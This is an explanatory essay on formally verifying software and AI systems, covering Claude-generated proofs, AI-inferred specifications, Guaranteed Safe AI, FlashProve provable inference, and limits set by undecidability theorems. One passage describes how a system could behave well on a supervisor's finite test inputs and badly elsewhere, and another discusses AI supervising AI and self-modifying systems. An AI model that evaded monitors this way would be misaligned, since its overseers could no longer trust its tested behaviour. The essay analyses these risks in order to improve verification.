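A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory that the program is allowed to use. An assertion is a check that programmers put in the code.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and took a few weeks. Rocq's small core checked them, so nobody has to read them or trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) had expected in *Prediction* that this kind of checking would make writing proofs a good task for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

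Fuzzing could never establish the same statement, because there are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describes a bug in an image decoder that appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so random testing was unlikely to find it.

The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Where Claude found a bug, it patched the code and proved the new version, so the guarantee doesn't cover the old one. The 239 successes alone don't give a success rate, because Claude also failed on some targets, whose specifications Anthropic is publishing.

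Other projects show similar savings. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a smart-contract language. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. Lean (2026), the proof assistant's website, reports that the work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, though Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. Inc. Russia reports that another AI tool verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for under $500. Three specialists had earlier spent five months on a similar task. In pure mathematics, Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform used for it.

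AI that writes proofs could close some of the gaps around learned models. In 2025, Komendantskaya thought that verifying a mature neural network verifier was close to infeasible, but that may already be out of date. AI could also help prove that GPU kernels do what TorchLean assumes they do.

### Why the specifications were so short

The library project needed hardly any new specifications, because the fuzz tests already contained them. A fuzz test checks that the program doesn't crash on the inputs tested, and the theorem extends this to all files up to a size limit, which is the precondition P. The postcondition Q is nearly the same for every library, whether it decompresses files or reads XML.

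Q also doesn't require the output to be correct, so an image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy it. The property is still valuable for a library that handles files from strangers, because attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a computer.

For a neural network, the same property would cover very little of the danger. A pedestrian detector mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. The code that does this arithmetic may have memory errors, and proving that it has none would be worthwhile. But the detector can miss a pedestrian without any memory error, and the program will still exit normally.

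Proving that output is correct requires a longer specification, which ordinary software often has. In RiSE MSR's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), a Microsoft researcher describes how AI agents produced more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for about 50 data structures and algorithms in a few weeks. These came from a standard textbook, which defines what each algorithm should do. For example, a sorting program must return the same items in increasing order. No textbook gives a comparable definition for detecting pedestrians.

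### Can AI write the specification too?

If people struggle to write specifications, a language model might write them instead. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives some evidence on this. A logic bug breaks a rule the program should follow, often without causing a crash. The rule is usually implicit, so anyone looking for the bug must first work out what the program is supposed to do.

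The researchers used 21 known bugs in four projects, including the database SQLite. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 looked for bugs by trying to prove the code correct in an informal argument, which no proof assistant checked. In another, it reviewed the code as an agent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results:

| Method | Bugs found when given the rule | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule |
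|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 |

Once the model had the specification, it almost always found the error. But the comparison probably overstates how hard it is to infer specifications, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the bug broke, which also indicated where to look.

Models are also getting better at inferring the rules. When they reviewed code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement comes from memory, since the newer models could recall many of the older bugs. But of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 found none.

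This progress may not carry over to neural networks. Source code contains names, comments and a structure that reveal what the programmer wanted, whereas a network's weights encode only what training produced, including its mistakes. The best record of what people wanted is the set of labelled examples, but a model that extends those labels to every possible image is itself a classifier that would need verification.

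Somebody also has to check a specification that AI has written, because a proof assistant can't do that. Suppose a model specifies sorting as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the proof assistant will accept a proof that the program meets its specification. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that automated specifications can create a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

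The cryptography company Succinct met this problem when it used Claude to formalise a proof from a research paper. People had to compare every definition and theorem statement with the paper by hand. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this comparison was the main human bottleneck and was harder than writing the proofs. Most of the time went into rewriting Claude's definitions until people could read them. Succinct at least had a paper that explained what the definitions should mean.

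### Guaranteed Safe AI and the physical world

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to their effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and co-authors propose a framework with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

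The braking car fits this pattern. Its world model is the equations of motion, and its specification is the absence of collisions. Dalrymple and co-authors want comparable guarantees for much more general systems, and they accept a bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee.

Critics object that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a world model that predicts what the sequence does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people would require a model of the people who read it.

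Defenders reply that useful specifications can be much narrower. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. For the synthesiser, P and Q can refer to strings of letters, so the proof doesn't require a model of the body. But a synthesiser could still satisfy the specification while making a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list of known pathogens. The critics' objection therefore holds for a property such as "harmless", although some narrower properties are worth proving.

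The critics also argued in 2024 that AI would help much more with proofs than with models and specifications. AI now helps with proofs on a scale that few people expected. The results on logic bugs suggest that it is helping with specifications too, at least for software, but they are not evidence about models of biology or human behaviour.

### Proof as one layer of defence

A proof can be useful without covering everything that might go wrong. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover. The proofs did not cover the landing itself, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission. Perfect software would let engineers concentrate on the remaining 80%.

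jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of this idea. Somebody used Claude to help fuzz a program that had been proved correct in Lean. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors. The two bugs that did appear were both outside what the proofs covered, and one of them was in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The proof had narrowed the search to the parts nobody had verified.

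Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, is more sceptical. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more faults in the code through its own tests. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, considers proof an important line of defence against cyberattacks but doesn't expect it to solve every problem. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people start using an application.

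These views are compatible. After a system is proved correct, any remaining faults lie in the proof's assumptions or in the gap between the specification and what people want. That gap is small for a file decompressor, but for a camera system or a chatbot it contains most of the failures people worry about, so a proof protects against much less.

### Is this the model that the proof is about?

Another objection concerns products that run on computers the customer doesn't control. A company could publish a proof about one model and answer customers with a cheaper one, without the customers being able to tell.

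Anthropic and several partners have built a prototype, FlashProve, that addresses this. The provider sends each reply with a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated it. The customer needs only a short commitment to the model's weights, not the weights themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. For a 1,024-token request, the proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proof has a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times ordinary use.

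A FlashProve proof shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is true or safe. Combined with a separate proof that the model has a property, it would show that the system a customer is using has that property. Nobody yet has such a separate proof for a model of this size.

FlashProve's developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, but they don't promise that the research paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. People have to compare them by hand, as they did with Succinct's definitions.

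### Do undecidability theorems rule out verified AI?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses three classical theorems to argue that a verifier for general AI is mathematically impossible, so no progress in AI or modelling can help. The theorems are true, but they don't prevent anyone from verifying a particular network.

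Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "never outputs 17". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem rules out a universal method, but it allows proofs about individual programs and verifiers that sometimes answer "unknown". Claude's work on the libraries is consistent with this, since it proved many cases and failed on others.

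For a fixed network, bounded questions are decidable. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible inputs of full length. Running it on all of these and on the shorter inputs would settle any precisely stated question about its next-token scores. Nobody could ever do this, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, not undecidability. Bollig shows that for ReLU networks with linear conditions, an algorithm can settle the question even over infinitely many real-valued inputs.

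Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that has enough arithmetic, and whose rules a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier will fail to certify some safe systems. But an incomplete verifier, such as one based on interval propagation, can still be useful. Gödel's theorem also isn't an obstacle to answering a bounded question about a fixed network, because a record of the finite computation that settles the question is a proof.

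Gumbau Mezquita answers the point that real computers are finite by citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950). By this theorem, no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no algorithm can settle every safety question for all possible finite machines. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that such questions are decidable for any one fixed finite structure, which is what a company needs if it deploys a known network on known hardware. Some results can also be proved for every size, such as the gradient theorem of George and colleagues, which holds for graphs with any number of operations.

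The paper adds that even the fixed case can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is a worst-case result, like NP-completeness. The paper's example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, a finite number but far too many to check. The libraries have vastly more possible inputs than that, yet Claude found proofs that cover them all, because a proof doesn't have to go through the cases one at a time.

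### Systems that rewrite themselves

The paper's main new theorem concerns AI that modifies its own code. Suppose a fixed rule turns each version of a program into the next and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. Gumbau Mezquita infers that one can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

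A small example shows that this inference doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it returns a non-negative whole number for every input and never returns 17, and each modification adds 10 to all of its answers. A program that always returns 7 is safe, but its next version always returns 17, so this modification rule meets the theorem's conditions. If the starting program always returns 0 instead, its later versions return 10, 20, 30 and so on. They never stop changing, and they are all safe because 17 isn't a multiple of 10. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but a one-line proof is enough to show that this program's versions are all safe.

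Engineers could also choose a rule that installs a new version only if it comes with a machine-checked proof of safety. This rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. That may be right, since the system would have to reject improvements that it couldn't prove safe. The theorem doesn't establish how much would be lost by rejecting them, which is a practical question.

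The paper also rejects the idea that one AI could supervise another, arguing that a weaker supervisor sees too little and an equally capable one is just as hard to verify. The claim about weaker supervisors rests on a theorem about schemes that judge a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For any such scheme, one can build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a fair warning about test suites, including tests of the guardrails that filter requests to a chatbot and its answers.

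But a verifier doesn't have to work this way, because it can read the program, as interval propagation does. A supervisor can also be much simpler than the system it supervises. Rocq's core, for example, is small and doesn't rewrite itself, yet it could check 180 million lines of proof that it was unable to find.

Undecidability does matter for systems with no limit on their running time or memory, such as the looping network of Bournez and colleagues. The same is true of an AI agent whose designers set no limit on its steps or memory.

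All of these theorems assume that somebody has already defined a set of safe behaviours, and are about whether an algorithm can recognise its members. Nobody has managed to define that set for a pedestrian detector or a chatbot.
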